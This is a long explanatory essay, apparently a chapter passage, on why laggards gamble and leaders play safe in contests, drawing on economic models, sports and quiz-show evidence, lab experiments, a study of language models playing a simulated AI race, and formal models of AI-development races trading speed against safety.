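Regulation can prevent a board from making this choice. After the 2008 financial crisis, an American law limited incentive pay for senior executives at rescued firms to long-term restricted stock, and banned severance pay. In Laux's model, restricted stock suits an executive who takes too many risks, but the ban removes the remedy for one who takes too few. In Citci and Inci's model, the ban could increase gambling, because a fixed wage and shares don't always stop an executive from taking excessive risks to keep her job, but adding severance pay does.

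## Why leaders play safe and laggards take risks in a contest

Severance pay can stop a manager from gambling because she takes risks for a firm that can change her pay. But contestants can also gamble when they act only for themselves and nobody is judging their ability. If rewards depend only on relative position, position alone can lead contestants to take risks when behind and play safe when ahead.

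In sport, people say that the laggard, the contestant who is behind, has nothing to lose. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, modeled this idea as an endless race between two players, who choose between a technology with steady progress and one with erratic progress. Under certain conditions, the leader chooses the steady technology and the laggard chooses the erratic one. Economists call this a choice of variance because the players choose how spread out their results will be rather than how good they are on average.

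### How a wider spread helps the laggard

Suppose two firms are racing to have the better product by a deadline, and one is 1 unit ahead. Both expect to make the same progress from now on, so only luck can change the order. If the difference in their luck is normally distributed, the laggard's chance of winning depends on the standard deviation of that difference.

| Spread of remaining luck | Laggard's chance of winning |
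|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 4 | 40% |

A wider spread makes both a win and a heavy defeat more likely, but a heavy defeat leaves the laggard no worse off than a narrow one. With a spread of 2 instead of 0.5, the laggard's expected progress could be 3 units lower and it would still have the same 2.3% chance of winning. If the prize were proportional to the final lead, the spread would make no difference to a firm that cared only about its average winnings.

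The leader can reduce the role of its own luck in the contest, but not the role of the laggard's. Suppose each firm can choose a safe strategy with a spread of 0.5 or a risky one with a spread of 2, and their luck is independent. The laggard wins 8% of the time if both play safe, 31% if only the laggard takes the risk, and 36% if both do.

Contestants can also change how much risk they take during the contest. If the leader's score were certain and the leader never reacted, a laggard with a spread of 2 could gamble until it edged ahead and then stop, which would double its chance of winning from 31% to 62%. But the former leader would then be behind and have a reason to gamble too. If whoever is behind always gambles, the original laggard's chance falls back to 31%.

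*Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* finds that a contestant should generally maximize variability in a weak position and minimize it in a strong one, whether the contest has one round or many, although an intermediate level is sometimes best.

How much risk contestants take depends on where they think they stand. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) finds that overconfident players who wrongly believe they have a large advantage take fewer risks than rational players would.

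### When both contestants take risks

Anderson and Cabral (2007), in *Go for broke or play it safe?*, studied a contest with no deadline. Two players continuously receive payoffs that depend on how far ahead or behind they are, just as firms' profits depend on the gap between their products. The players can affect how much the gap between them fluctuates, but not its average movement. Patient players play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind.

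The reason lies in the standard equation for a game of this kind. Let *p* be a player's present payoff, *V* the average of its future payoffs, with nearer ones counting for more, *s* the spread of the gap's movements, and *r* the player's impatience. Then

*V* = *p* + (*s*² / 2*r*)*V*″

where *V*″ measures how the graph of *V* bends. As with the value of a reputation, a player gains from risk where the graph bends upwards. According to the equation, this happens exactly where *V* is greater than *p*, so a player wants risk when it expects to do better in future than it is doing now. A firm that dominates its market can hardly do better, while a firm that earns almost nothing can hardly do worse.

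The players must be patient because an impatient player cares mainly about the next small change in its payoff. An impatient leader might gamble if one more step would bring a large jump in profit.

Anderson and Cabral also give a condition under which both players take risks when neither is too far ahead, so that one of them soon becomes dominant. The equation shows that both players must then expect to do better in future than now, which is possible only if their combined payoff can grow. It can't grow if one player's gain is always the other's loss. Barilla and Gonçalves (2023) point out in *The Dynamics of Instability* that players with strictly opposed interests can't both expect to benefit from instability.

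The condition is simpler for two evenly matched and very patient players. Both take risks when they are level if each earns less there than the average of what it would earn far ahead and far behind. In the three markets below, a dominant firm earns $10 million a year and its rival earns nothing, so that average is $5 million.

| What each firm earns when they are level | Choice when level | Choice when one is ahead |
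|---|---|---|
| $1 million, because close rivals cut prices | Both take risks | The laggard takes risks, and so does the leader until it earns $5 million |
| $5 million, because they share a fixed total | Neither gains from risk | The laggard takes risks and the leader plays safe |
| $6 million, because customers like having two suppliers | Both play safe | The leader plays safe, and the laggard takes risks only once it earns less than $5 million |

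A narrow leader may want to take risks as much as its rival does if being nearly level is unprofitable. The tendency for leaders to play safe and laggards to take risks is most reliable when the players compete for a fixed total payoff or when one is far ahead.

Evenly matched players may also take risks to avoid working hard. Suppose two firms are level, and one makes extra effort worth 0.1 units of progress. If the spread of their luck is 0.5, that firm's chance of winning rises from 50% to 58%, but if the spread is 2, it rises only to 52%. Equal and rational rivals who choose both risk and effort can therefore end up taking high risks and making little effort.

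### Why the laggard takes a different path

The leader can't prevent the laggard from getting lucky, but it may be able to get the same luck by copying what the laggard does. If two sailing boats stay close together, the same wind reaches both, and their order is unlikely to change. In a two-boat race, the leader therefore tries to "cover" the other boat by matching its course.

Suppose each contestant's remaining luck has a spread of 1 and the gap is again 1. If the correlation between their luck is 0.9, most of the luck cancels out and the laggard wins only 1.3% of the time. If their luck is independent, the laggard wins 24% of the time. It would still win 18% of the time if taking the independent path reduced its expected progress by 0.3 units, so the laggard can greatly improve its chances by choosing a path that is worse on average.

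*Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models this choice in research. For example, two laboratories looking for a better superconductor must each choose a type of ceramic to work on. Their results are independent if they choose different types, but if they choose the same one, both succeed or both fail. Their budgets are fixed, so neither can get ahead by spending more.

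Suppose path A succeeds 50% of the time and path B 45%. If both laboratories take A, the gap never changes. If the leader takes A and the laggard takes B, the laggard gains a step 22.5% of the time, when it succeeds and the leader fails, and the leader gains one 27.5% of the time. Taking B gives the laggard some chance of catching up, but on average it falls further behind.

The laggard can't take path B every time, because the leader would then take B as well. The contest resembles matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. When the paths are equally good, both laboratories choose at random with equal odds. When A is slightly better, the leader is more likely to choose A and the laggard is more likely to choose B.

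In many earlier models, the leader worked harder and pulled ahead because it had more to gain from a longer lead than the laggard had to lose. In Cabral's model, the contestants' efforts and total payoff are fixed, so the leader's advantage grows only because of the path the laggard chooses.

The main result applies when the leader is far ahead and the two paths are nearly equally good. If A is much better, both contestants choose it. The result also requires them to choose at the same time. Cabral suspected that a leader who could see the laggard's choice first would pull ahead faster, and that a laggard who could see the leader's choice would have an offsetting advantage. With more than two contestants, a leader can't always match everyone, and sailing tactics become much more complicated.

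In Zwiebel's model, the average manager also wants to share her peers' luck, but her reason is that it lets an evaluator judge her accurately. The leader in Cabral's model would copy the laggard even without an evaluator, and even if everybody already knew exactly how able both were.

### The "Hail Mary pass"

In American football, a Hail Mary pass is a long, desperate throw by a team that is about to lose. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models a contest in which the laggard can make such attempts or give up.

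Two contestants compete for one prize, and each pays a running cost to stay in. Only the current leader can win, and the win comes at a random time, with a constant average rate. Each contestant can use a safe method, which makes steady progress, or a risky one, which may be faster or slower on average than the safe one. Both can see the gap between them, and a contestant who leaves can't return.

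A laggard that stays in the contest always uses the risky method, however little progress that method makes on average. If the laggard played safe, the leader could do the same and the gap would never close. The laggard would then be paying to stay in a contest it was certain to lose.

Suppose the prize is worth 20 and each contestant pays 1 a year. The leader succeeds at a rate of 20% a year, and the contestants discount future money by 5% a year. The safe method advances a contestant 1 unit a year. The risky method advances a contestant by the same amount on average, with a spread of 1 over a year. Liu's equations imply that the laggard keeps gambling until it is about 2 units behind, then gives up.

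| Change to the example | Gap at which the laggard gives up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| The prize is worth 40 | 3.0 |
| The risky method has a spread of only 0.5 | 1.0 |
| The risky method makes half as much progress on average | 1.6 |

As the spread shrinks towards zero, so does the gap at which the laggard leaves, because luck is its only reason to stay.

The leader's choice depends on how fast the risky method is. If *π* is its average advantage over the safe method, *σ* its spread, *r* the discount rate and *λ* the leader's rate of success, the leader uses it throughout when

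*π* / *σ* ≥ ½ √(*r* + *λ*) × *f*

where *f* is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the prize becomes larger relative to the cost. In the example, *f* is about 0.89, so the risky method must be at least 22% faster on average. If it is no faster than the safe method, the leader never uses it.

Between these limits, the leader plays safe while the gap is small but takes risks when the laggard is close to giving up. With a method that is 10% faster, it starts taking risks once the laggard is within about 0.85 units of leaving. A lucky result would drive the laggard out and remove the threat of being overtaken, and an unlucky one would still leave the leader well ahead. Liu calls this the preemptive motive.

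When the gap is small, the leader in this example turns down a method that would yield up to 22% more progress on average. This resembles excessive caution, but the leader is protecting its position rather than its reputation. In the model, progress affects only who is ahead, not how soon somebody succeeds. If faster progress also brought success sooner, a leader would have more reason to use the faster method.

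The freedom to leave also encourages risk, because a contestant whose gamble fails can quit rather than bear the full loss. *Outside options and risk attitude* (Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer, 2025) proves that giving people a fallback, such as bankruptcy or a different job, always makes their choices less risk-averse if they can decide whether to use it after seeing the result. It also proves the converse, that a fallback could explain any reduction in risk aversion. So when a laggard becomes bolder, an observer can't tell from its choices alone whether its attitude to risk has changed or it has gained a fallback.

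### Laggards who give up

Older models of patent races often predicted that a laggard would stop competing rather than gamble. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Drew Fudenberg and colleagues showed that even a tiny head start can make rivals give up if they can't overtake the leader. The leader can respond to any extra effort, so a laggard would spend money and still lose. Competition continues if research has several stages and a laggard can take the lead by completing one first. It can also continue if the leader can't see exactly how much its rivals are investing.

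Discouragement can reduce effort even if nobody leaves the contest. Ryvkin (2022), in *To Fight or to Give Up?*, studied two players who can see each other's positions and have a fixed deadline. They work hard while they are level, but effort collapses quickly once one takes the lead. A larger prize or more capable players may therefore fail to increase total effort.

In *Keep on Fighting*, Clark, Nilssen and Sand (2014) modelled a series of contests in which each win gives an advantage in the next. They found that the laggard can always be expected to work harder than its rival at some stage, most likely when it is far behind or the series is nearly over.

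Whether the contest has a definite end also matters. In Barilla and Gonçalves's model, two players divide a fixed total indefinitely, as political parties or countries with a territorial dispute might. Neither can win once and for all, and a player's share can't fall below zero. Suppose a party has 5% of the vote and causes an upheaval that would move its share up or down by 10 points with equal probability. It ends with 15% or nothing, an average of 7.5%. The floor at zero makes this gamble favourable for a party with 5% but not for one with 50%, so the most disadvantaged players create the most instability.

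These gambles bring the disadvantaged player only limited gains, because in the model it stops creating instability once its position is tolerable. The contest then settles at a division that neither side would disturb, which is the worst such division for that player.

Falling further behind can therefore reduce risk-taking instead of increasing it. In Liu's contest, a laggard slightly behind gambles, but one far behind quits. Researchers who measured risk-taking only among the remaining contestants would miss those who quit. If they instead counted the quitters' inactivity as caution, they would wrongly conclude that falling behind makes contestants careful.

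### How contests differ from reputational models

The manager at −10 in the earlier example has to reach a fixed threshold to be retained, while a laggard in a contest has to catch a rival who can move further ahead. The rival's progress may lead the laggard to start taking risks even if its own results have not worsened, but would not give a manager judged against a fixed standard a reason to do so.

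Players in a contest can also have a reason to gamble when they know everything about each other except how their luck will turn out, so better information about their ability wouldn't remove it. A sole owner who bears every loss may choose the same long shot as a hired manager, because it gives the firm its best chance of winning. An employer could stop an employee from gambling by promising to keep her whatever the result, but that promise wouldn't stop a firm that is about to lose a market from gambling.

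Many real managers face both motives, since boards and investors compare them with rivals. But fund managers far ahead of their peers also took more risk, as Zwiebel's model predicts. A simple contest model can't easily explain this, because a clear leader should protect its position.

### When a laggard's risk benefits others

A laggard's gamble can be useful if the public needs only the best result. In the earlier example with unit spreads, the leader expects to finish at 1 and the laggard at 0. If the laggard's luck has a correlation of 0.9 with the leader's, the better of the two results averages almost exactly 1. If the laggard chooses an approach whose luck is independent of the leader's, that average rises to 1.20. It is still 1.14 if the independent approach lowers the laggard's expected result by 0.3. The laggard usually fails, but when it succeeds, the public gets a better result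 than the leader's. This could happen when two laboratories are looking for the same vaccine.

The gamble is less useful if people depend on the laggard's own result. A lagging firm's existing customers, for example, may get a worse product on average and benefit little from the leader's. If a gamble changes only who gets a fixed prize, as when two firms compete for the same contract, one firm gains what the other loses, and anything they spend on the gamble is wasted.

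A contest's organizer may want to keep a laggard in the race. Liu considers a version in which the laggard can also succeed, but at a lower rate, and the organizer wants success as soon as possible. Suppose the leader succeeds at a rate of 20% a year and the laggard at 10%, and each pays 1 a year to compete. With a budget of 6, the organizer should give everything to the winner. With a budget of 8, it should split the money almost equally, because both contestants will then stay until one succeeds.

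Risk is more likely to do harm when outsiders bear part of the loss. Suppose the prize is worth 100, and the independent path with the extra loss of 0.3 also has a 1% chance of an accident that would cost outsiders 1,000. The path raises the laggard's chance of winning from 1.3% to 18%, a gain worth about 17. If each unit of quality in the better product is worth 50 to the public, the path gives the public an average benefit of about 7 but an average accident loss of 10. The laggard would take the path even if it had to pay for the accident, because most of its gain comes at the leader's expense. In a race where unsafe speed can cause a disaster, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), outsiders could lose far more than the prize is worth.

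## Experiments and competitions that test the effect of falling behind

Researchers can usually see how a firm's plans turned out, but not how risky they were. A firm with a bad year may have gambled and lost, or played safe and been unlucky. In some sports and laboratory games, contestants commit to a choice before anyone knows the result, so researchers can measure how risky the choice was and test whether people take more risk when they are behind.

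### Weightlifters who announce their risks

Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied weightlifting at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. Athletes get three attempts at each of two types of lift, and their final score is the sum of their best successful lift of each type. They must announce the weight before each attempt. A heavier weight adds more to the score if the lift succeeds but makes failure more likely, so the study used the announced weight to measure risk. It compared the choices each of 3,763 athletes made at different stages of the same competition, so differences in strength or training between athletes don't explain the results.

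Other things being equal, athletes in first place took the least risk. The announced weight rose with each step down the ranking as far as sixth place, where athletes chose about 1.8 kg more than they would have in first, or half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. The difference was 0.9 kg in simpler estimates that don't correct for the effect of earlier attempts on rank. The extra weight shrank below sixth place, and from about eighteenth place down, athletes took no more risk than the leader.

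This pattern fits the choice-of-variance prediction that laggards take more risk than leaders, and the idea that contestants who are too far behind stop gambling, since an athlete in twentieth place can hardly win a medal by adding 2 kg. In the simpler estimates, neighbouring places differed most between first and second and between third and fourth. Only the top three win medals, so an athlete in fourth place has much more to gain from moving up than one in third. Athletes also announced about 1.2 kg more when the rival ahead was close and the one behind was far away, and about 1.2 kg less in the reverse case.

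Each extra kilogram reduced the chance of a successful lift by about 1.2 percentage points, so the extra 1.8 kg reduced the chance for an athlete in sixth place by about two points. Whether the extra weight was worth attempting depends on what the athlete had already lifted. Suppose an athlete has a 56% chance of lifting 150 kg and a 54% chance of lifting 151.8 kg. With no successful lift so far, the athlete would average 84 kg by attempting 150 kg and about 82 kg by attempting 151.8 kg. But an athlete who had already lifted 148 kg would improve that score by 1.1 kg on average with the lighter bar and 2.0 kg with the heavier one. Some of the extra risk was therefore probably worth taking even for an athlete who cared only about total weight.

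Leaders were also more likely to fail at a given weight. The chance of success was at least 10 percentage points higher in sixth place than in first. Genakos and Pagliero suspect psychological pressure, because tiredness didn't explain the difference and athletes performed worse at the more prestigious championships. A leader who expects to perform badly under pressure has another reason to choose a lighter bar. But success rates kept rising further down the ranking, so pressure can't explain why athletes below sixth place took less risk.

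### Quiz champions who bet to stay ahead

Contestants on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* end each game by betting some, all or none of their winnings on a final question. Normally they need to win the game, but in the Tournament of Champions the four highest-scoring losers also reach the semi-finals. Boyle and Shapira (2012), in *The Liability of Leading*, found that when a good score was enough to advance, leaders, rather than those behind them, tended to take excessive risks.

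According to HuffPost (2011), which interviewed both researchers, the study covered 55 games between 1990 and 2001. A losing contestant with $8,000 had an 80% chance of advancing, and one with $9,300 was almost certain to advance. Although the contestants knew this, more than half of the leaders bet to win the game, and 56% of those who did were eliminated. Among leaders who already had at least $9,300, 43% still bet something.

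In one 2001 game, the leader had $7,800 and her nearest rival had $7,000. She bet $6,201 and he bet $1,000. Both answered wrongly, so he won with $6,000 to her $1,599. If she had bet only the $200 she needed to reach $8,000, she would have won.

She bet enough that a correct answer would give her $14,001, one dollar more than her rival could reach by doubling his money. She was covering him, as the leading boat does in a two-boat race, but in this game that required a large risk. Her mistake was to protect first place when she only needed a place in the semi-finals. *The Liability of Leading* argues that leaders make such bets because they focus on staying ahead, while followers focus on both winning and surviving.

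The figures don't show exactly how much these bets cost. A leader with $12,000 could bet $2,000 and still be safe, so some of the 43% would have been safe even if they lost their bets. Some leaders who bet to win had too little money to be safe even if they bet nothing. However, *The Perils of Betting to Win*, an earlier working paper by Boyle and Shapira (2006), compared the bets with the best response in each game and found that very few players chose it.

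### Too little risk and too much

*Hold or roll* (Seale, Stein and Rapoport, 2014) found that players took too little risk in the "jeopardy race game", in which contestants take turns building up points. During a turn, a player can "hold", which keeps the points from that turn and passes the move to her rival, or "roll", which may earn more points but risks a temporary setback.

Suppose each roll has a five-in-six chance of adding 4 points and a one-in-six chance of wiping out the points from that turn. A player has 24 points from this turn and needs 28 to win, and her rival will almost certainly win on the next turn. Rolling again lowers her expected points for the turn from 24 to 23.3 but raises her chance of winning from almost nothing to 83%, so she should roll again.

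Across three experiments, players held more often than they would in equilibrium, where each player's strategy is the best response to the other's. The bias was much smaller when players had to decide in advance how long to keep rolling. This may be because a player who decides one roll at a time has to think before each roll about the points she could lose.

Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, found that people took too much risk in tournaments where the best strategy was to take none. In the most competitive version, fewer than 10% of participants followed that strategy in the first rounds, and most of the others took more risk as the game went on. Any mistake in such a game means taking too much risk, so confusion could explain part of this result. But participants took less risk when they faced fewer contestants or couldn't see what the winners had chosen, so competition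 probably mattered too.

*Rational Long Shot in Dynamic Tournament with Interim Performance Feedback* (Lee and Wang, 2012) describes a two-person tournament in which people followed the theory more closely. Players learned the score partway through and then chose between a safer and a riskier tactic. When the risky tactic was the right choice in theory, 71% of participants chose it, and this rose to 81% when it was the better choice whatever the opponent did.

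### A race between Safe and Unsafe development

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested the effect of position in a game where speed is risky. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies in a technology race. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. The players then saw each other's choice and progress.

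Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and players who tie share the prize. Players also earn points in each round. If the rival chooses Safe, a player earns 1 point for choosing Safe and 2.4 for choosing Unsafe. If the rival chooses Unsafe, the player earns 0.6 for Safe and 2 for Unsafe. Choosing Unsafe therefore earns a player 1.4 points more in a round, whatever the rival does.

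Players don't know when the race will end. It lasts at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of stopping after the fifth and after each later round, so the average length is nine rounds.

At the end, the winner may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. If the players tie, both face this risk, but a player who finishes behind never does. The probability of a setback is the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who chose Unsafe in six rounds out of nine has a 40% chance of a setback.

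The table shows a player's average earnings in a nine-round race if both players make the same choice every time.

| Player's choice | Rival's choice | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected participants to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the rates after the first round were almost identical, at 56.4% and 55.8%. They also expected choices in the race to depend on participants' attitudes to risk, which they measured by asking each person to pick one of six gambles. But people who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

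The researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10% after seeing that participants were not behaving as their original model predicted. This group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than the other two groups. But South Africans made up 69% of this group, compared with 23% of the group with a maximum risk of 60% and 43% of the group with a maximum risk of 90%.

### Does falling behind drive Unsafe choices?

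The claim in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis the researchers ran after their hypotheses failed. They used 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards to estimate how the odds of an Unsafe move depended on the state of the race.

In one of the two full models, being further ahead made an Unsafe move less likely, but the effect was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (coefficient −0.238, p = 0.113). In the other, which also accounts for each player's first move, the effect was larger and just reached significance (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048).

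The two coefficients apply only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. After other moves, the effect of position is weaker or reversed. The next table uses the second model, which is more favourable to the paper's claim. It shows how often a player who would choose Unsafe half the time at an average position would choose it when one step further ahead.

| Player's last move | Rival's last move | Chance of Unsafe when one step further ahead |
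|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 43% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 48% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 54% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 55% |

After choosing Unsafe, players were more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. In simpler models that estimate one effect of position for all situations, being ahead goes with slightly more Unsafe play, but the effect is not significant at the usual level. Because Unsafe moves put players ahead, someone who usually chooses Unsafe will often be in the lead, so this doesn't prove that leading makes people reckless.

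The rival's last move predicted choices better than position did. In the full models, when the players' positions were equal and the player's own last move was Safe, the odds of an Unsafe move were more than 80% higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. But in the preregistered type of model, which allows some pairs to be generally riskier than others, this effect was less than half as large and not significant (p = 0.057). In that model, the player's own last move was the strongest predictor, and people who had just chosen Unsafe tended to switch to Safe.

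Even a clear effect of position would not show that people were afraid of falling behind, because under the rules a player who stays behind has little to lose from Unsafe moves. A player who is certain to lose gains 1.4 points from each Unsafe move and risks nothing. A player who is certain to win a nine-round race has about 110 points at stake. For that player, the added risk of a setback from each Unsafe move takes away an average of about 1.2 points when the maximum risk is 10%, 7 points when it is 60% and 11 points when it is 90%.

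With a maximum of 90%, the loser can score more on average than the winner. Suppose one player always chooses Unsafe, and the other chooses Safe once and then Unsafe for the remaining eight rounds. The second player finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 points for certain, while the winner earns only 11.8 on average. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that deliberately staying behind can be the safer strategy in this case. A player who chooses Unsafe while behind may therefore be collecting points without risk rather than trying to catch up.

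A lagging company doesn't usually have this protection, because it can lose customers or face lawsuits if its own product fails. A better test would expose both players to setbacks and give randomly chosen players a head start, so that being ahead or behind no longer depended on their earlier choices.

### Language models in the same race

A month later, in *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the two-player game. The team, which included Fernández Domingos and Han, also repeated the human regression on the public data and got almost exactly the same coefficients. This confirms the calculations, but it does not show that the interpretation is right.

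The team first tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller language model that was not one of the seven, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time, updated that state after a move 22% of the time, and calculated expected payoffs 17% of the time. A model like this can give a valid answer in every round without working out who is ahead. The seven models might have done better, but the team didn't give them this test.

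The seven models played very differently. To find out what their choices depended on, the researchers trained a separate statistical model for each one and another for the human participants. These statistical models predicted Unsafe moves from the player's last move, the rival's last move, the gap between the two players, the maximum risk and the round number. The last two columns show how much of the prediction came from the gap and from the rival's last move.

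| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds | Weight of the gap | Weight of the rival's last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 56% | 14% | 48% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 44% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 4% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 0% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 23% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 27% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 13% | 7% |

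GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but its choices depended much less than theirs on the rival's previous move. The weights don't show whether being behind made Unsafe moves more or less likely, and some mean little. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe so rarely that the statistical model was no better than chance at telling its Unsafe moves from its Safe ones. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, and because it played against a copy of itself, the rival's previous move mostly revealed the level of risk.

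In races with three to five players, the effect of position also depended on the prompt. With no personality in its prompt, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When the prompt described a company executive who liked risk, the figures were 63% and 50%. The researchers think the pattern probably reversed because players that had already made many Unsafe moves were more likely to be in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano behaved much the same in every position. Across the models tested, changing the executive from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised the rate of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, so the prompt could matter far more than the state of the race.

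Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models, prompts and settings they tested. They don't treat the models as substitutes for human participants, or the rate of Safe moves as a measure of how safe a model is in general.

### Contests without an evaluator

None of these studies includes a manager whose ability is being judged. They can show how people respond to being behind when rewards depend on relative results, but not whether a manager takes risks to save a job or avoids them to protect a reputation. The weightlifting study comes closest, because coaches typically choose the weights, and a coach's career may depend on the results. But Genakos and Pagliero had no data on the coaches' careers, so they couldn't separate a coach's interests from an athlete's.

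The contestants also had less to lose than a struggling firm. A weightlifter who fails an attempt keeps the best earlier lift, and a participant in the online race could lose only a few pounds sterling, but a firm whose gamble fails may close. This may partly explain why distressed American banks generally reduced their risk, whereas weightlifters just behind the leaders increased theirs.

An experiment could test whether people who fall behind take more risk to win the contest or to keep their jobs. One participant would choose projects for a second participant, who bears the losses and decides whether to keep the first. The researchers would randomly decide who starts behind a rival and whose job is guaranteed. If people who start behind take more risk even when their jobs are guaranteed, they want to win the contest, but if they do so only when they can be dismissed, they are trying to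 keep their jobs.

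## Models of AI races in which speed costs safety

In Fernández Domingos and Han's online race, a player who finished behind could not suffer a setback. Most models of the race to build advanced AI instead assume that all developers lose if one causes a disaster. These models describe a safety race, in which moving faster raises the chance of a disaster. They differ on whose work creates the danger and on whether a longer lead makes the leader more careful.

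### How a lead pays for safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, gave the first formal model of such a race. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds the first AI. The project then succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

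If every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but the threat of being overtaken by the second team limits how careful the leader can be. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the second team could win by choosing just under 0.6. Winning would be worth almost 0.6 to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The leader must therefore lower its safety level to 0.4, where the second team no longer gains by overtaking it.

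In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 0.5, disaster is certain if the top two teams are level. The risk falls to 60% with a lead of 0.2, 20% with a lead of 0.4 and zero with a lead of 0.5. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk, but a close rival raises it by causing the leader to take fewer precautions.

When teams know only their own capability, weaker teams take fewer precautions. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, a team with capability 1.2 chooses a safety level of 0.8, and one with capability 0.3 chooses 0.2. The stronger team still wins, so the race is very dangerous only if both teams are weak.

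Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing the teams' capabilities generally makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities that are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster is zero if no team knows any capability, including its own, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if both teams know both. But the teams choose only once and at the same time, so they can't use what they know to respond to each other.

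### Racing and pacing

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that can change their speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). The capability frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research or in society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed between 0 and 1. A disaster can occur only when the frontier is above the threshold. The hazard is the rate at which a disaster occurs, given that none has occurred yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and the firms ignore losses to anyone else.

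A firm's profit grows as its own capability rises and shrinks as its rival's rises. For illustration, suppose that at full speed a firm's own progress adds 0.3 a year to the growth rate of its profit, and its rival's progress subtracts 0.1. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at a rate of 0.2. The safety threshold rises at a speed of 0.5, the firms discount future profits at a rate of 0.25, and the hazard above the threshold is constant.

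Two firms level at the threshold could pace, advancing together at the threshold's speed. Their profits would then grow at 0.1 a year with no risk, which is worth 1 / (0.25 − 0.1) = 6.67 years of present profit to each. If they race forever, each gets 1 / (0.25 − 0.2 + hazard). The two values are equal at a hazard of 0.10, or about a 9.5% chance of disaster in a year. Above that hazard, both firms would prefer to pace.

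That doesn't guarantee they will, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategy profiles. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind always races, while the leader races only to a chosen distance above the threshold and then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. When the firms are level, they pause if they are not too far above the threshold, then pace along it.

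| Hazard above the threshold | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Which profiles are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.0 | 6.67 | Racing |
| 0.12 | 5.88 | 6.67 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.20 | 4.00 | 6.67 | Pacing |

Pacing becomes an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.10, the same level at which the two firms start to prefer it, but racing remains an equilibrium up to 0.15. If a leader at the threshold paces for a short time while its rival never slows down, it avoids the hazard for that time but falls behind its racing path by half a unit of capability per year of pacing. This lowers all its later profits at a rate of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 0.15. When both firms slow down, each also avoids the harm from its rival's progress, so the loss is only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

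Between 0.10 and 0.15, two firms that would both rather pace may still race because each expects the other to race. Faster safety progress lowers both limits, which would be 0.04 and 0.06 if the threshold rose at 0.8 instead of 0.5.

### What a racing laggard does to the risk

In this model, the hazard depends only on how far the frontier is above the threshold. A laggard can therefore race without adding any danger until it reaches the frontier. Its speed can even help reduce the danger, because the leader is more willing to wait for a laggard that will catch up sooner.

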